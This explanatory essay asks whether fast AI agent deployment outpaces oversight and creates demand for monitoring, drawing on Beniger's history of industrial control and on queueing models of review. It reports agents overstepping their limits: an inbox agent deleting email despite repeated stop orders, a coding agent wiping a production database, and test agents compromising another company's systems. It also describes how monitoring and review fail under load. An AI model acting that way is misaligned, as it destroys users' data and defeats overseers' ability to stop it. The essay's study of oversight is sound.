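# Whether faster AI deployment creates a control gap and a demand for monitoring

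## What a control gap is and how it might create demand for monitoring

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools. A chatbot can advise someone on how to tidy an email inbox, while an agent with access to the inbox can delete the messages itself. Organisations are giving agents more work and more authority to do it, and some observers think agents already do more than anyone can check. Some also expect this problem to lead to a solution, because people who cannot tell what their systems are doing will pay for ways to find out.

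A small case from February 2026 shows the difficulty. The AI researcher Summer Yue asked OpenClaw, an agent program running on a home computer, to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and told it to take no action without permission. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation, replacing earlier text with a shorter version to fit the model's input limit. The instruction to wait was lost, and the agent began deleting email. A screenshot that Willison (2026) described on his blog shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what was going on, objecting at 6:01, and ordering the agent to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03, while the deletion commands continued. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer.

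The claim that faster deployment leads to better monitoring has three links:

- Deployment outruns oversight.
- The shortfall creates demand for monitoring.
- The monitoring restores control.

Many people claim that AI deployment is moving faster than oversight. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026), in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, blame competition for pushing AI into use too fast, and Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, write that enterprises deploy agents faster than they can govern them. Neither statement is a measurement, and neither settles whether a control gap would lead companies to buy monitoring or whether that monitoring would work. Any of these links can fail while the others hold. A company might keep its agents slow enough to check and still buy monitoring that works, perhaps because a regulator asks for it. Another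 might run agents it cannot check and spend nothing on monitoring. A third might spend heavily on dashboards and still be unable to stop an agent in time.

### What overseers have to work with

Oversight covers everything people and organisations do to keep control of a system, including setting limits on it and watching, reviewing or stopping it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) similarly defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Monitoring is the part of oversight that collects and checks information about what a system is doing or has done.

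An agent typically works in steps. The software gives a language model the goal, and the model replies with an action, such as a command to run or a request to another program. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which picks the next action. One task can take hundreds of steps. An approval prompt shows a person the next action and pauses the agent until they allow or refuse it. A log is a timestamped record of the actions that somebody can read later. An automated monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that checks the agent's actions and flags or blocks some of them.

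Observability is how well an operator can work out what a system is doing from such records and signals. Telukunta and colleagues describe agent observability tools as organising the records into traces, which can include the model's reasoning, its plans and each tool use. Yue could have seen from a bare list of commands that messages were disappearing, but a good trace might also have shown that the instruction to wait had been lost.

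These devices involve a person at different points in the work, which affects what that person can catch or stop. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later command. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes between reviewing an action afterward, intervening during it, and continuously monitoring the whole system, and holds that people must be able to intervene in irreversible actions while they are under way. For example, a log of an irreversible deletion can help assign blame or prevent another deletion, but it cannot restore the data.

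### Control as a loop, and what delay does to it

Control is the ability to compare what a system does with what people want of it, and to correct it in time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, but it describes the same kind of loop, in which a controller senses, decides, intervenes and then senses again. Its running example is a thermostat, which reads the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. A thermostat that takes one reading a year will fail to keep the room comfortable, even if the heater is powerful and the setting is right.

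The loop can break at any point. Yue saw the deletions and knew they were wrong, but had no quick way to stop them. At PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, nobody had time to look. On April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider, Railway. The founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds and complained that there was no confirmation step, Information Age reported. In July 2026, the delay was in noticing. Between July 11 and 13, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on July 19 and began containment on July 20.

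Delays in review matter with agents because an agent can take many actions before anyone notices a mistake. If an agent acts every 5 seconds and a person reviews its log once an hour, the agent takes 720 actions between reviews. If a mistake is equally likely at any time, it will occur on average 30 minutes before the next review starts. The agent will take another 360 actions in those 30 minutes, some of which may build on the mistake. If the review takes ten minutes and the agent keeps running, that adds 120 more.

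The number of actions between reviews is the agent's speed multiplied by the delay. Reviewing every minute would cut that number to 12, as would keeping the hourly review and slowing the agent to one action every five minutes.

Making actions reversible also helps, because it allows more time to correct them. Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that after the PocketOS deletion, Railway recovered the data and changed its programming interface so that deletions stay reversible for 48 hours, as was already the case for deletions made through its web dashboard. The change closed much of this gap without anyone watching agents more closely, which counts against the idea that a control gap must produce demand for monitoring.

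### The control gap as a difference between two rates

A control gap is the shortfall between what deployed systems do and what those responsible can check and correct in time. One way to put numbers on it is to compare how fast actions needing review arrive with how fast reviewers clear them. *AI Space Physics* (2026) writes the backlog as

next backlog = max(0, current backlog + arrivals − review capacity).

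If arrivals exceed capacity on average, the backlog grows without limit.

Suppose a firm runs four agents at the speed above, which together take 2,880 actions an hour, and 5% of those actions (144) need a person's judgement because they move money or delete something. Two reviewers who spend a minute on each case can clear 120 an hour, so the backlog grows by 24 cases an hour and reaches 192 by the end of an eight-hour day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies Little's law, a standard result about queues, to the review of AI output. Under this law, waiting time equals backlog divided by throughput, so the newest case will wait 1.6 hours. An agent that keeps working will take 1,152 more actions before anyone looks at that case. An agent that stops and waits for approval will do no further damage, but the firm will lose the work it would have done in that time.

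Matching review capacity to the average load is not enough, because cases arrive irregularly. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, models requests for human review as a queue with random arrivals and variable review times. The table applies the *SARC* formula to one reviewer who can clear 60 cases an hour and an agent that keeps acting every 5 seconds.

| Cases arriving per hour | Average wait for the reviewer | Agent's actions during the wait |
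| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 1 minute | 12 |
| 54 | 9 minutes | 108 |
| 59 | 59 minutes | 708 |
| 60 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

A reviewer who is busy almost all the time looks efficient but may be close to useless as a safeguard, because actions can wait a long time for review. *SARC* compares this wait with the time during which someone can still undo the action. If the wait is longer, even a careful review comes too late.

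An operator whose backlog keeps growing has to slow the agents, add reviewers, review only a sample, or automate some of the review. In the example, slowing the agents by a sixth would reduce the load to 120 cases an hour, which still leaves no slack. A third reviewer would raise capacity to 180. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's load and, above that limit, slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding staff. It also recommends that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and people review the rest. *SARC* has a stricter rule that the system should refuse an action if nobody can answer in time.

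*Flow-by-Flow* shows that when a firm samples its agents' work with a fixed number of reviewers, the share they examine has to fall as fast as demand rises. A firm whose agents double their output each year can therefore check only half the share it checked the year before. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an automated monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions will raise 10,000 false alarms per million. For the firm with four agents, that means about 29 an hour, which would take up nearly half of one reviewer's time. The same work warns that if nobody chooses an approach, reviewers may skim, queues may stall, or teams may weaken the check.

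Control requires a wide enough range of responses as well as speed. The law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s, holds that a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that call for different ones. With fewer, it will eventually meet a disturbance it cannot correct.

An operator who can only allow or refuse an action cannot repair a half-finished data transfer, no matter how good the trace is. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) concludes that a measurement contributes to control only when it connects to a decision rule and a means of intervening. Telukunta and colleagues express Ashby's law as an inequality in which the variety of human responses, multiplied by a factor for what tools contribute, must at least equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. A firm would probably struggle to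 count either side precisely, but the inequality seems useful as a prompt to ask what an operator could do about an alert.

### Need, demand and supply

A control gap is milder than a loss of control. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a September 2026 report by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI described loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A firm with a control gap may go for months without harm because its agents happen to behave well. It may not even know that it has a gap, because it doesn't hear about actions that nobody checks.

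That is one reason to separate the need for monitoring from the demand for it. A need exists when monitoring would prevent more harm than it costs, whoever suffers the harm. Demand exists only when somebody will pay for it. There can be a need without demand if the losses fall mainly on customers or strangers, or if a cheaper remedy is available, such as Railway's 48-hour delay. An agent may also save less than it seems to once checking is included. *Queue & AI* (2026) finds, in a mathematical model, that AI help relieves an overloaded team only if it reduces the total human attention the work requires, including reviewing the output and correcting errors that slip through. A manager whose agent saves less than expected can spend more on review, use the agent less, or check less carefully.

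A firm can pay for monitoring that does not help. Telukunta and colleagues examined 22 tools for managing agents and found none that fully covered the failures that emerge when many agents interact. They scored the tools against their own framework, so the result is suggestive at best, but it points to a need that buyers might struggle to meet at any price. More monitoring can even make matters worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred, and argues that the second can be less safe, because each referral uses up the reviewer's attention and pushes them towards approving everything. Sales of monitoring software are therefore weak evidence of whether firms have regained control or whether they need monitoring.

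Four views differ on how faster deployment, a control gap and demand for monitoring are connected. The sociologist James Beniger argued that industrial processes once ran faster than the means of managing them, and that this crisis of control led to new information technology. A more optimistic view is that markets will now do the same for AI, because firms that want the benefits of agents will pay for the control they need to use them. An economic objection is that when checking an agent's work costs much more than producing it, firms can profit by deploying agents unchecked. The human-factors view, which Mitchell and colleagues trace to Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", is that operators become less able to step in as an automated system does more, so they may no longer be able to make good use of better information.

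## Beniger's account of the industrial crisis of control

Beniger wrote *The Control Revolution* (1986) to explain where the information society came from. He dated it to the nineteenth century, though most writers on the subject thought it had only just arrived or was about to. He traced it to steam power, which made factories and railroads run too fast for people to manage by the old means.

Before steam, goods moved at the speed of wind, water and animals, rarely more than a few miles an hour according to a passage from Beniger's book quoted by Kirkus Reviews. News of a late delivery moved at about the same pace. An owner could run a business by talking to the people in it and writing to everyone else. Steam multiplied the speed and volume of goods. But the business historian JoAnne Yates (1991) points out in *Investing in Information* that until the telegraph reached the United States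 in 1844, a message could travel only as fast as a person could, so nobody could send word ahead of a train.

The publisher's summary of *The Control Revolution*, reproduced on Monoskop, lists the problems that followed, including fatal train wrecks, lost shipments, freight cars that went missing for months, and stock that firms could not sell quickly enough. Beniger called this the crisis of control. On this account, the response was bureaucracy and new information technology, from the telegraph and typewriter to punched cards and radio, and the computer merely continued that response.

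In a 1995 review of the book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi summarizes Beniger's thesis as the claim that machine industry involves such large, fast flows of goods that it cannot work at all unless someone manages them. A railroad that cannot keep track of its trains has collisions, and a factory that makes more than it can sell runs out of cash. So firms had a strong reason to find better methods of managing these flows, and those that found them could use steam more fully than those that did not.

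### What control requires

Beniger traced the word "control" to a medieval Latin verb meaning to check something against the rolls, the cylinders of paper that served as official records. Most of his theory builds on this idea of checking, describing control as a loop that, like a thermostat, compares conditions with a goal. According to the extracts in Whiki's *Beniger 1986*, the comparison requires information processing, and the loop also requires two-way communication to carry instructions out and report the results back.

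To control its stations, a railroad must both give orders and receive reports. If it sends every station a rule book but gets no reports back, head office cannot tell whether anyone follows the rules or whether the rules work. Reports are not enough either if head office has no means of giving orders.

Beniger concluded from this that a society's ability to maintain control is directly proportional to the development of its information technologies. "Directly proportional" is hard to take literally, since neither quantity has an agreed unit. As a rough tendency, the claim implies that control gets worse whenever production speeds up and the means of reporting do not.

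Beniger's use of "technology" covers much more than machines. He regarded bureaucracy as the general means of controlling any large social system, in use since about 3000 BC, though it took something like its modern form only in the late Industrial Revolution. Shalizi notes that the term also includes product standardization and advertising. This breadth lets the thesis explain a great deal but makes it harder to refute, because almost any new business practice of the period can count as a response to the crisis.

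### Rationalization as discarding information

An office with too much information can process more of it or decide in advance to ignore some. Beniger called the second method rationalization, a term from the sociologist Max Weber, and defined it as destroying or ignoring information so that the rest is easier to process.

The standard form is a good example. Yates writes that in the mid-nineteenth century, people wrote routine reports by hand on blank paper, with the figures buried in the text. Writers could leave out or change a category, and anyone compiling the results had to hunt for the numbers. A printed form put each item in the same place on every report.

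Suppose forty station agents each send their superintendent a 300-word letter every day. At 200 words a minute, reading them takes an hour, and comparing them takes longer. If each agent fills in six numbers on a form instead, a clerk can copy all 240 onto one sheet, and the superintendent can scan a column to find the station whose figure is unusual. The form saves time by leaving out everything else the agents would have written, so an agent who thinks a bridge is weakening may have nowhere on the form to say so.

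Beniger applied the same idea to people. An official who treats everyone in a category alike needs to know far less about each person than one who must consider family and kinship, so the same office can govern many more people. Beniger and Nass (1984) compared rationalization with what computer scientists call preprocessing, which means selecting and structuring information before a computer handles it. Using US census data, they reported that the share of the workforce doing such work had risen steadily relative to other informational activities.

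### The railroads

Railroads are the best case for Beniger's argument, because they were the first part of the economy to run at industrial speed and mistakes on them killed people. The Western Railroad ran trains in both directions over a single track between Worcester, Massachusetts, and Albany, New York, so trains could pass each other only at sidings. Without a telegraph, each crew had to rely on a timetable and a watch to know where the other train should be. Even at 20 miles an hour, a conductor whose watch was five minutes slow would be more than a mile and a half from the train's scheduled position.

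On October 5, 1841, two of the Western's passenger trains collided head-on. The crash killed a conductor and a passenger and injured seventeen other passengers, according to Wikipedia's *List of rail accidents (before 1880)*.

The company responded by reorganizing. A blogger's notes on Beniger's chapter, *The Industrial Revolution and the Crisis of Control* (2008), list synchronized watches for controlling train movements, three regional offices with firm lines of authority, rules about what data to collect, and standard procedures for decisions and feedback. All but the watches were changes to organization and procedure. The changes fit the theory closely because they gave employees a common standard to compare events with, a set route for reports, and a known person to decide how to respond.

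Other railroads made similar changes. AcaWiki's summary of Yates's 1989 book *Control Through Communication* says that after a series of collisions in the 1840s, railroads took firmer control of schedules and kept records on maintenance and track condition. Yates adds that railroads wanted to keep employees honest. Their employees handled money in many distant places, and much of the early reporting up the hierarchy documented monetary transactions.

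The problem in the 1850s was that some of the longest railroads lost money while short ones made it. Daniel McCallum, general superintendent of the New York and Erie Railroad, offered an explanation in 1855. He argued that the superintendent of a fifty-mile railroad could be out on the line constantly and know every employee personally, so even a poor management system might work, but that the same system would fail on a five-hundred-mile line.

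McCallum split the Erie Railroad into geographical divisions, each with a superintendent who was responsible for it and reported to headquarters. He also drew one of the first organizational charts in American business. Managers received monthly, weekly, daily and even hourly reports, which let them compare divisions in a way they could not have by traveling the line.

The telegraph made such frequent reporting useful. In 1851 the Erie's superintendent first sent orders by telegraph, which AcaWiki describes as scandalous at the time. By the middle of the decade the railroad routinely used the telegraph to manage schedules and check track conditions. With only a timetable, a train waiting at a siding for a late train may have to stay there until it comes. A dispatcher who learns by telegraph how late the other train is can tell the waiting train to go on to the next siding. By 1856 the Erie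 was collecting hourly data on its trains and filing it on special forms for managers to use later.

### Production, distribution and consumption

Beniger followed the crisis from transport into the rest of the economy. In production, some control devices were part of the machinery, such as James Watt's governor of 1788, which used feedback to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. Others were paper records. Under the shop-order system, each factory job had a numbered slip that listed the departments it would pass through and the work each would do. Foremen recorded the workers, machines, time, materials and wages used for the job on the slip, so a manager could find out what the job had cost without having watched it. Andrew Carnegie's steel business used vouchers in a similar way to compile detailed cost statements.

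Faster production put pressure on distribution. Factories needed crops sooner and in larger amounts, and specialized brokers began buying directly from farmers and selling directly to processors. The large wholesale houses built hierarchies of salaried managers to keep stock turning over and cash coming in.

Producers also needed people to want their goods. Power-driven rotary presses and mass mailing by rail let them reach customers across the country, whom they persuaded to consume more and to prefer one seller's product to another's. Advertising seems a looser kind of control than dispatching trains. A dispatcher gets a train to its set destination, while an advertiser tries to change what customers want, and they can ignore the advertisement.

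Beniger's figures for the office-equipment industry, which Yates (1992) cites in *Evolving Information Use in Firms, 1850-1920*, show how quickly businesses adopted information handling. Capital in that industry grew by 194% in the 1890s and by 182% in the following decade, compared with 67% and 81% for American manufacturing as a whole. Over the twenty years, office-equipment capital rose about eightfold while manufacturing capital tripled. The industry started from a very small base. According to census figures, its capital was $10 million in 1879 and $455 million in 1929, in constant dollars.

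### Whether the crises caused the inventions

These figures show that industry and the technology for managing it grew together, and that information equipment grew faster. They do not show which caused which. Office equipment might have spread because firms were losing control, because it became cheap, or because it was fashionable. Dates help distinguish these explanations, as do comparisons between firms under different amounts of pressure.

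The dates do not fit well with any claim that the crises produced the inventions. Watt's governor came more than half a century before the Western Railroad collision, and Beniger placed the beginnings of telegraphy in the 1830s, also before the collision. Yates's two papers allow a comparison between the original use of several other devices and their later business use.

| Device | Origin or earlier use | Adoption by firms |
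| --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon paper | Available since early in the nineteenth century, for use with a pencil or stylus | 1880s and 1890s, with the typewriter |
| Graphs | Government statistics and scientific data, for at least a century | Around 1900 |
| Typewriter | Mass-produced from 1874 for court reporters and authors | 1880s and 1890s |
| Punched-card tabulator | 1890 US census | Late 1890s, with a few railroads and other firms |
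| Vertical filing | Adapted from library card indexes and introduced to business in 1893 | Early twentieth century |

People had made most of these devices for other purposes before growing businesses adopted them. Demand from those businesses then shaped the devices. For example, manufacturers developed a tab function for typewriters because firms were typing so many tables.

The punched-card tabulator is the clearest example of an invention made in response to overload, although its first overloaded customer was a government office counting people rather than a business that had lost control of its machines. Herman Hollerith developed it to speed up the processing of the 1890 census. When relations with the Census Bureau soured, he turned to railroads and other large firms and adapted the machines to their needs and complaints.

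One contemporary, William Henry Leffingwell, wrote in 1926 that business demand had created the whole office-machinery industry. He argued that inventors had little reason to work on such machines until firms adopted similar methods and became a mass market. He was writing a manual for the trade association of office-appliance makers, which had an interest in presenting its products as an answer to a need. Even so, his account plausibly explains why the devices improved so quickly once firms began to buy them.

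Comparisons across industries support Beniger's account more strongly. The business historian Alfred Chandler, whose *The Visible Hand* (1977) Beniger drew on, surveyed every American industrial company with more than $20 million in assets in 1917. These companies were concentrated in industries such as steel and oil refining, where technology allowed mass production and distribution, and were missing from others such as textiles and shoes. Firms in all these industries operated in the same country and had access to the same telegraphs and typewriters, so the contrast suggests that fast, high-volume technology favoured large managerial hierarchies.

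In *Elaborations, Revisions, Dissents* (1997), the historian Richard R. John examines Chandler's influence. John, who had reviewed Beniger's book for *Isis* in 1988 ("Out of Control"), lists Beniger among the social scientists who interpreted Chandler's ideas. He remarks that few of the non-historians who drew on Chandler's *The Visible Hand* shared its preoccupation with causation and periods. He also stresses that Chandler credited most of the savings in big firms to coordinating physical goods, and only modest savings to cheaper information. This emphasis is in some tension with Beniger's history, which gives information the central role.

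Chandler's order of events is also open to dispute. *Getting it right the first time*, a study of Chandler and the anthracite coal industry, argues that important managerial reforms came early enough that the techniques already existed when the problems arose. If so, some firms met the crisis with methods they already had.

### Why some firms adopted the new methods and others did not

Losing control was not enough to make firms invest in information. The Illinois Central, at one point the longest railroad in the country, for decades collected only the information it needed for safety, honesty and avoiding a cash crisis. Its managers believed in personal leadership, and inefficiency did not hurt them much because it had less competition than many eastern lines and earned extra money by selling land that Congress had granted it. The railroad began to change only in 1887, under a new president,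 Stuyvesant Fish, who believed in monitoring data closely. By then competition had cut profits and the federal Interstate Commerce Commission was demanding reports.

Yates concludes that growth alone did not necessarily create demand for extensive operating information. This counts only partly against Beniger, because a railroad that can afford its inefficiency is arguably not in a crisis.

The Eastern Railroad of Massachusetts is a harder case. In August 1871 a collision at its Revere station, near Boston, killed about thirty people. According to an account in US Deadly Events' *1871 — Aug 26, Trains Collide*, one of the railroad's branches was still single track and ran entirely by schedule, without the telegraph, and a number of its stations had no telegraph office. This was twenty years after the Erie's first telegraphed orders and thirty after the Western's collision. The danger was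 well known and the telegraph was available, but the company did not use it to run trains on that branch. American Heritage's *The Great Rail Wreck At Revere* attributes the disaster mainly to rigidity of mind.

Outsiders sometimes had to push railroads to adopt better equipment. Charles Francis Adams Jr., who investigated railroads for Massachusetts, wrote in the preface to *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879) that one great aim of his job had been to use accident reports to bring improvements such as the Westinghouse brake and electric signals into general use. The railroads were not good at making such improvements collectively. Schwantes, in *Knowledge Generation, Managerial Reform, and Self-Regulation in the Nineteenth-Century American Railroad Industry*, describes voluntary associations that railroad officials set up to agree on common standards. Most published a flurry of reports and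 then faded away without achieving real reform.

Yates's main addition to this account is what she calls ideology, a shared set of beliefs about how to manage. From the 1880s, a movement for "systematic management" taught that efficiency came from written procedures and regular reports. Magazines and consultants spread the idea, and managers copied firms that had adopted it. Growing firms needed better coordination, but they could have achieved it in other ways. Japanese firms, for example, later relied much more on spoken, horizontal coordination.

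The Scovill Manufacturing Company, a Connecticut brass maker, shows both forces. During the 1880s its workforce grew from 400 to more than 1,000, and its outgoing letters went from filling about five 1,000-page volumes a year to nine or ten. In 1888, as Beniger would predict, it bought a typewriter, a machine that had been on the market for over a decade. Yet in 1887 the same management had rejected printed shop rules on principle, arguing that they were useless without someone there to enforce them and unnecessary if someone was. John Goss, the president's college-educated son, introduced written orders in the early twentieth century, starting in a single small department. The workforce had grown only moderately since 1887, so the new belief in system seems to have mattered more than any new loss of control.

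Fashion sometimes delayed the adoption of office equipment and sometimes encouraged it. At the chemical maker Du Pont, General Henry du Pont still wrote with a quill, and the clerks had to plot secretly to get a typewriter into the office. A younger relative, Francis du Pont, eagerly bought the latest office devices but still managed erratically. Scovill ended up with more reports than it could use. Around 1918, a statistician listed them all and found several that served no purpose, and Goss cancelled them. Some of the eightfold growth in office-equipment capital therefore probably went to equipment that gave only the appearance of control.

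### Armies, governments and other countries

Shalizi admires the book but finds it odd that Beniger says so little about the military, which depends on command and control. The omission matters for the causal argument because armies had to coordinate large numbers of people long before factories did, and businesses may have borrowed their methods. At least one direct link is Captain Henry Metcalfe, who developed new methods of accounting for work while managing an Army arsenal and later described a shop-order system to American mechanical engineers in the 1880s.

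Shalizi's other main objection is that the book deals almost entirely with the United States, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of steam from those of American business culture. In *The social and technological origins of the information society*, Weller and Bawden (2005) extend the idea of a control crisis to England between 1830 and 1900. They find that the methods of control created communication infrastructure still in use in 2005 and set a precedent for government intervention and social surveillance.

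Evidence from the Netherlands and Germany fits this account less well. In *Control through Communication in a Comparative Perspective*, Ketelaar tests Yates's findings abroad, using research on seven Dutch companies and studies of German record-keeping. Firms and public offices there adopted similar technologies, mostly between 1880 and 1930, about a decade later than in the United States. But Ketelaar concludes that technology enabled and promoted the changes without being their primary cause, and gives considerable credit to committed managers and to networks of record-keeping specialists and suppliers.

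Government offices often adopted new information-processing methods before businesses did. Hollerith's machines went to census bureaus in the United States and the Netherlands before insurers and railroads took them up. Hendrikus Colijn, a former cabinet minister, brought information-processing methods from the civil service when he became managing director in 1914 of the oil company that later became part of Royal Dutch/Shell. Town halls had many records to keep, but few of them had to keep pace with steam-powered industry. Size and complexity therefore explain early adoption by government offices better than industrial speed does.

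### Whether control came back

Beniger wrote that the new technology began to restore the economic and political control that local communities had lost during industrialization, but that this control was increasingly centralized. It therefore often went to different people from those who had lost it. A foreman who had run a shop floor by word of mouth, for example, now filled in slips for an office. Workers and managers often resented this change, and according to AcaWiki's summary of Yates, companies tried to placate them with clubhouses, company magazines and shop committees.

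There is good evidence that central control improved. Shalizi reports Beniger's view that by the First World War the technology was good enough for the warring powers to run their economies by central planning, which would have been hard to imagine a century earlier.

Historians disagree about how well the railroads themselves were managed. La Vie des idées' *Disorder and the Contingent Paths*, a review of Richard White's 2011 history *Railroaded*, says that White portrays the western railroads as perpetually in crisis. Business historians such as Chandler had treated railroads as the source of efficient modern management. If White is right, a company could have divisions, reports and a telegraph and still be in disorder.

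Owning a telegraph did not guarantee that a company would use it to control its agents. Du Pont installed a private line in 1856 and used it to confirm orders and arrange fast deliveries of powder, but its sales agents were still cutting prices on their own authority near the end of the century. Repauno Chemical, which Du Pont partly owned, made its Chicago agent check with the home office before meeting a competitor's price. Du Pont's agent in the city mocked Repauno for this in 1888, though Du Pont eventually adopted Repauno's methods. Both companies could send the same telegrams, but they differed in whether head office required agents to ask first. Beniger's rule that control rises in proportion to information technology leaves out that decision.

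### From control back to speed

Shalizi, summarizing Beniger's argument, observes that improved control also made faster and larger operations possible. Refrigerated beef is a clear example. In the 1880s Swift and Armour slaughtered cattle in the Midwest and sent the meat by rail to eastern cities. A ten-word telegram from New York to Chicago had cost $1.55 in the 1850s, about fifty times the price of a letter, and Yates says the difference did not narrow. The two packers still paid about $200,000 a year for telegrams, because without rapid daily messages many carloads would have spoiled on the way or gone to places that could not sell them.

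The telegraph already existed when the packers built a business that they could not have managed without it, so this was hardly a case of an industry outgrowing its means of control and then inventing a remedy. The typewriter also helped firms grow, though its effect was milder. An experienced typist could produce about 75 words a minute, against about 25 with a pen, and Yates suggests that without this saving the cost of correspondence might have slowed the growth of firms like Scovill.

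This makes the history harder to interpret, because speed and control would rise together whichever came first. It also means that better control may not close the gap permanently. A railroad that knows exactly where its trains are can keep them farther apart, which makes passengers safer, or run more trains on the same track, which earns more money but leaves the dispatcher less time to correct a mistake.

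## The view that markets will supply the control AI needs

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect most companies to keep AI under control mainly for commercial reasons, because AI that makes too many mistakes is not worth using. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies but took decades to spread and stayed under human control.

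Like Beniger, Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the history of the factory. Before the Industrial Revolution, most jobs involved manual labour. As machines took over more of that labour, people invented many ways of operating and monitoring them, and factory workers now program robots, watch assembly lines and deal with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will likewise consist of controlling AI. They also expect people to spend more time specifying exactly what an AI system should do, a task already familiar from outsourcing software projects.

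In Beniger's account, railroads ran trains first and improved their management after some had collided. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen less with AI because they think firms will hold back systems they cannot control.

### Why the gap should limit itself

Narayanan and Kapoor write that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." A firm with an unreliable agent can keep it out of important work or pay for better control, and either choice narrows the control gap. They acknowledge that firms will always be tempted to let AI carry out larger tasks from start to finish, since human checks slow the work down. But this also makes the work harder to follow and mistakes more likely, which they think will discourage firms from giving up too much control.

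A made-up example shows when markets would supply control. Suppose an agent saves a firm $10 per task but makes a serious error in one task out of 50. For $2 per task, the firm can buy controls that prevent three-quarters of those errors. The firm's best choice depends on how much an error costs it.

| Cost of an error to the firm | Profit per task without controls | Profit per task with controls | Most profitable choice |
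| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $80 | $8.40 | $7.60 | Deploy without controls |
| $800 | −$6 | $4 | Deploy with controls |
| $4,000 | −$70 | −$12 | Do not deploy |

The argument holds in the second and third rows. In the first, errors harm the firm so little that it can ignore them, which is fine if they also do little harm to everyone else.

The firm also has to know how often the agent fails. If the firm believes an $800 error happens once in 1,000 tasks, it will expect to lose only 80 cents per task and will see no reason to spend $2 on controls. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to find out the failure rate gradually, by making an AI system prove itself on less important work before letting it make consequential decisions.

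### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

That answer depends on adoption being slow. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of an AI method, the development of products that use it, and the spread of those products through the economy. A new model can reach millions of people in a day, but they still need time to change how they work. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics because factories had to reorganise their layouts and working practices to benefit.

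They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. In earlier work, they compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. A major reason, they argue, is that it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every situation. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, partly because safety limited how quickly companies could expand testing.

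Their example of what can go wrong is a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the problem. The case shows why organisations should be cautious, but it fits poorly with the claim that they are, since hospitals were using the tool before its weaknesses became known.

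In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor returned to medicine in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Surveys showed that most American doctors used AI, but this included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor credit malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation with preventing widespread irresponsible use. These safeguards come mostly from law and the profession, so doctors' caution is only partial evidence of what a market would do without them.

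### Methods between trusting the model and approving every action

Narayanan and Kapoor think that discussions of AI control concentrate too much on two extremes: training the model to behave well and then leaving safety decisions to it, or having a person approve every action. They expect the second to fail in most settings, because the person will start approving actions without checking them or the firm will lose business to a less safe competitor. The risk of losing business is in tension with their confidence in markets, since it means that competition can hurt firms that control their AI as well as firms that don't.

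They recommend methods between these extremes, many of them borrowed from safety engineering and cybersecurity. The table shows how six of them apply to an agent that tidies an inbox, like the one that deleted Summer Yue's email.

| Method | How it works | Possible use with an inbox agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditing | Someone assesses the system before deployment or at intervals | Test it on a copy of the full inbox |
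| Monitoring | Software or people watch for unexpected behaviour as it happens, so that a person can step in | Send an alert when it deletes a message without permission |
| Fail-safe | The system falls back to a safe state when something malfunctions | Stop if the original instructions are missing |
| Circuit breaker | The system halts automatically when it crosses a set limit | Halt after 20 deletions in a minute |
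| Least privilege | The system gets only the access its task requires | Let it label messages but not delete them |
| Reversible actions | Designers make it possible to undo changes | Keep deleted messages for 30 days |

The agent passed an informal audit when Yue tried it on a small inbox. Monitoring alone would not have helped much either, because Yue saw the deletions and could not stop them. The other four methods could each have limited the damage without anyone watching. A firm could pay for those controls, or for a delay like the 48-hour one Railway added after the PocketOS deletion, instead of monitoring.

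Narayanan and Kapoor also list newer methods from AI safety research. For example, one AI model can judge whether another's proposed action is safe, or an agent can learn to refer uncertain decisions to a person.

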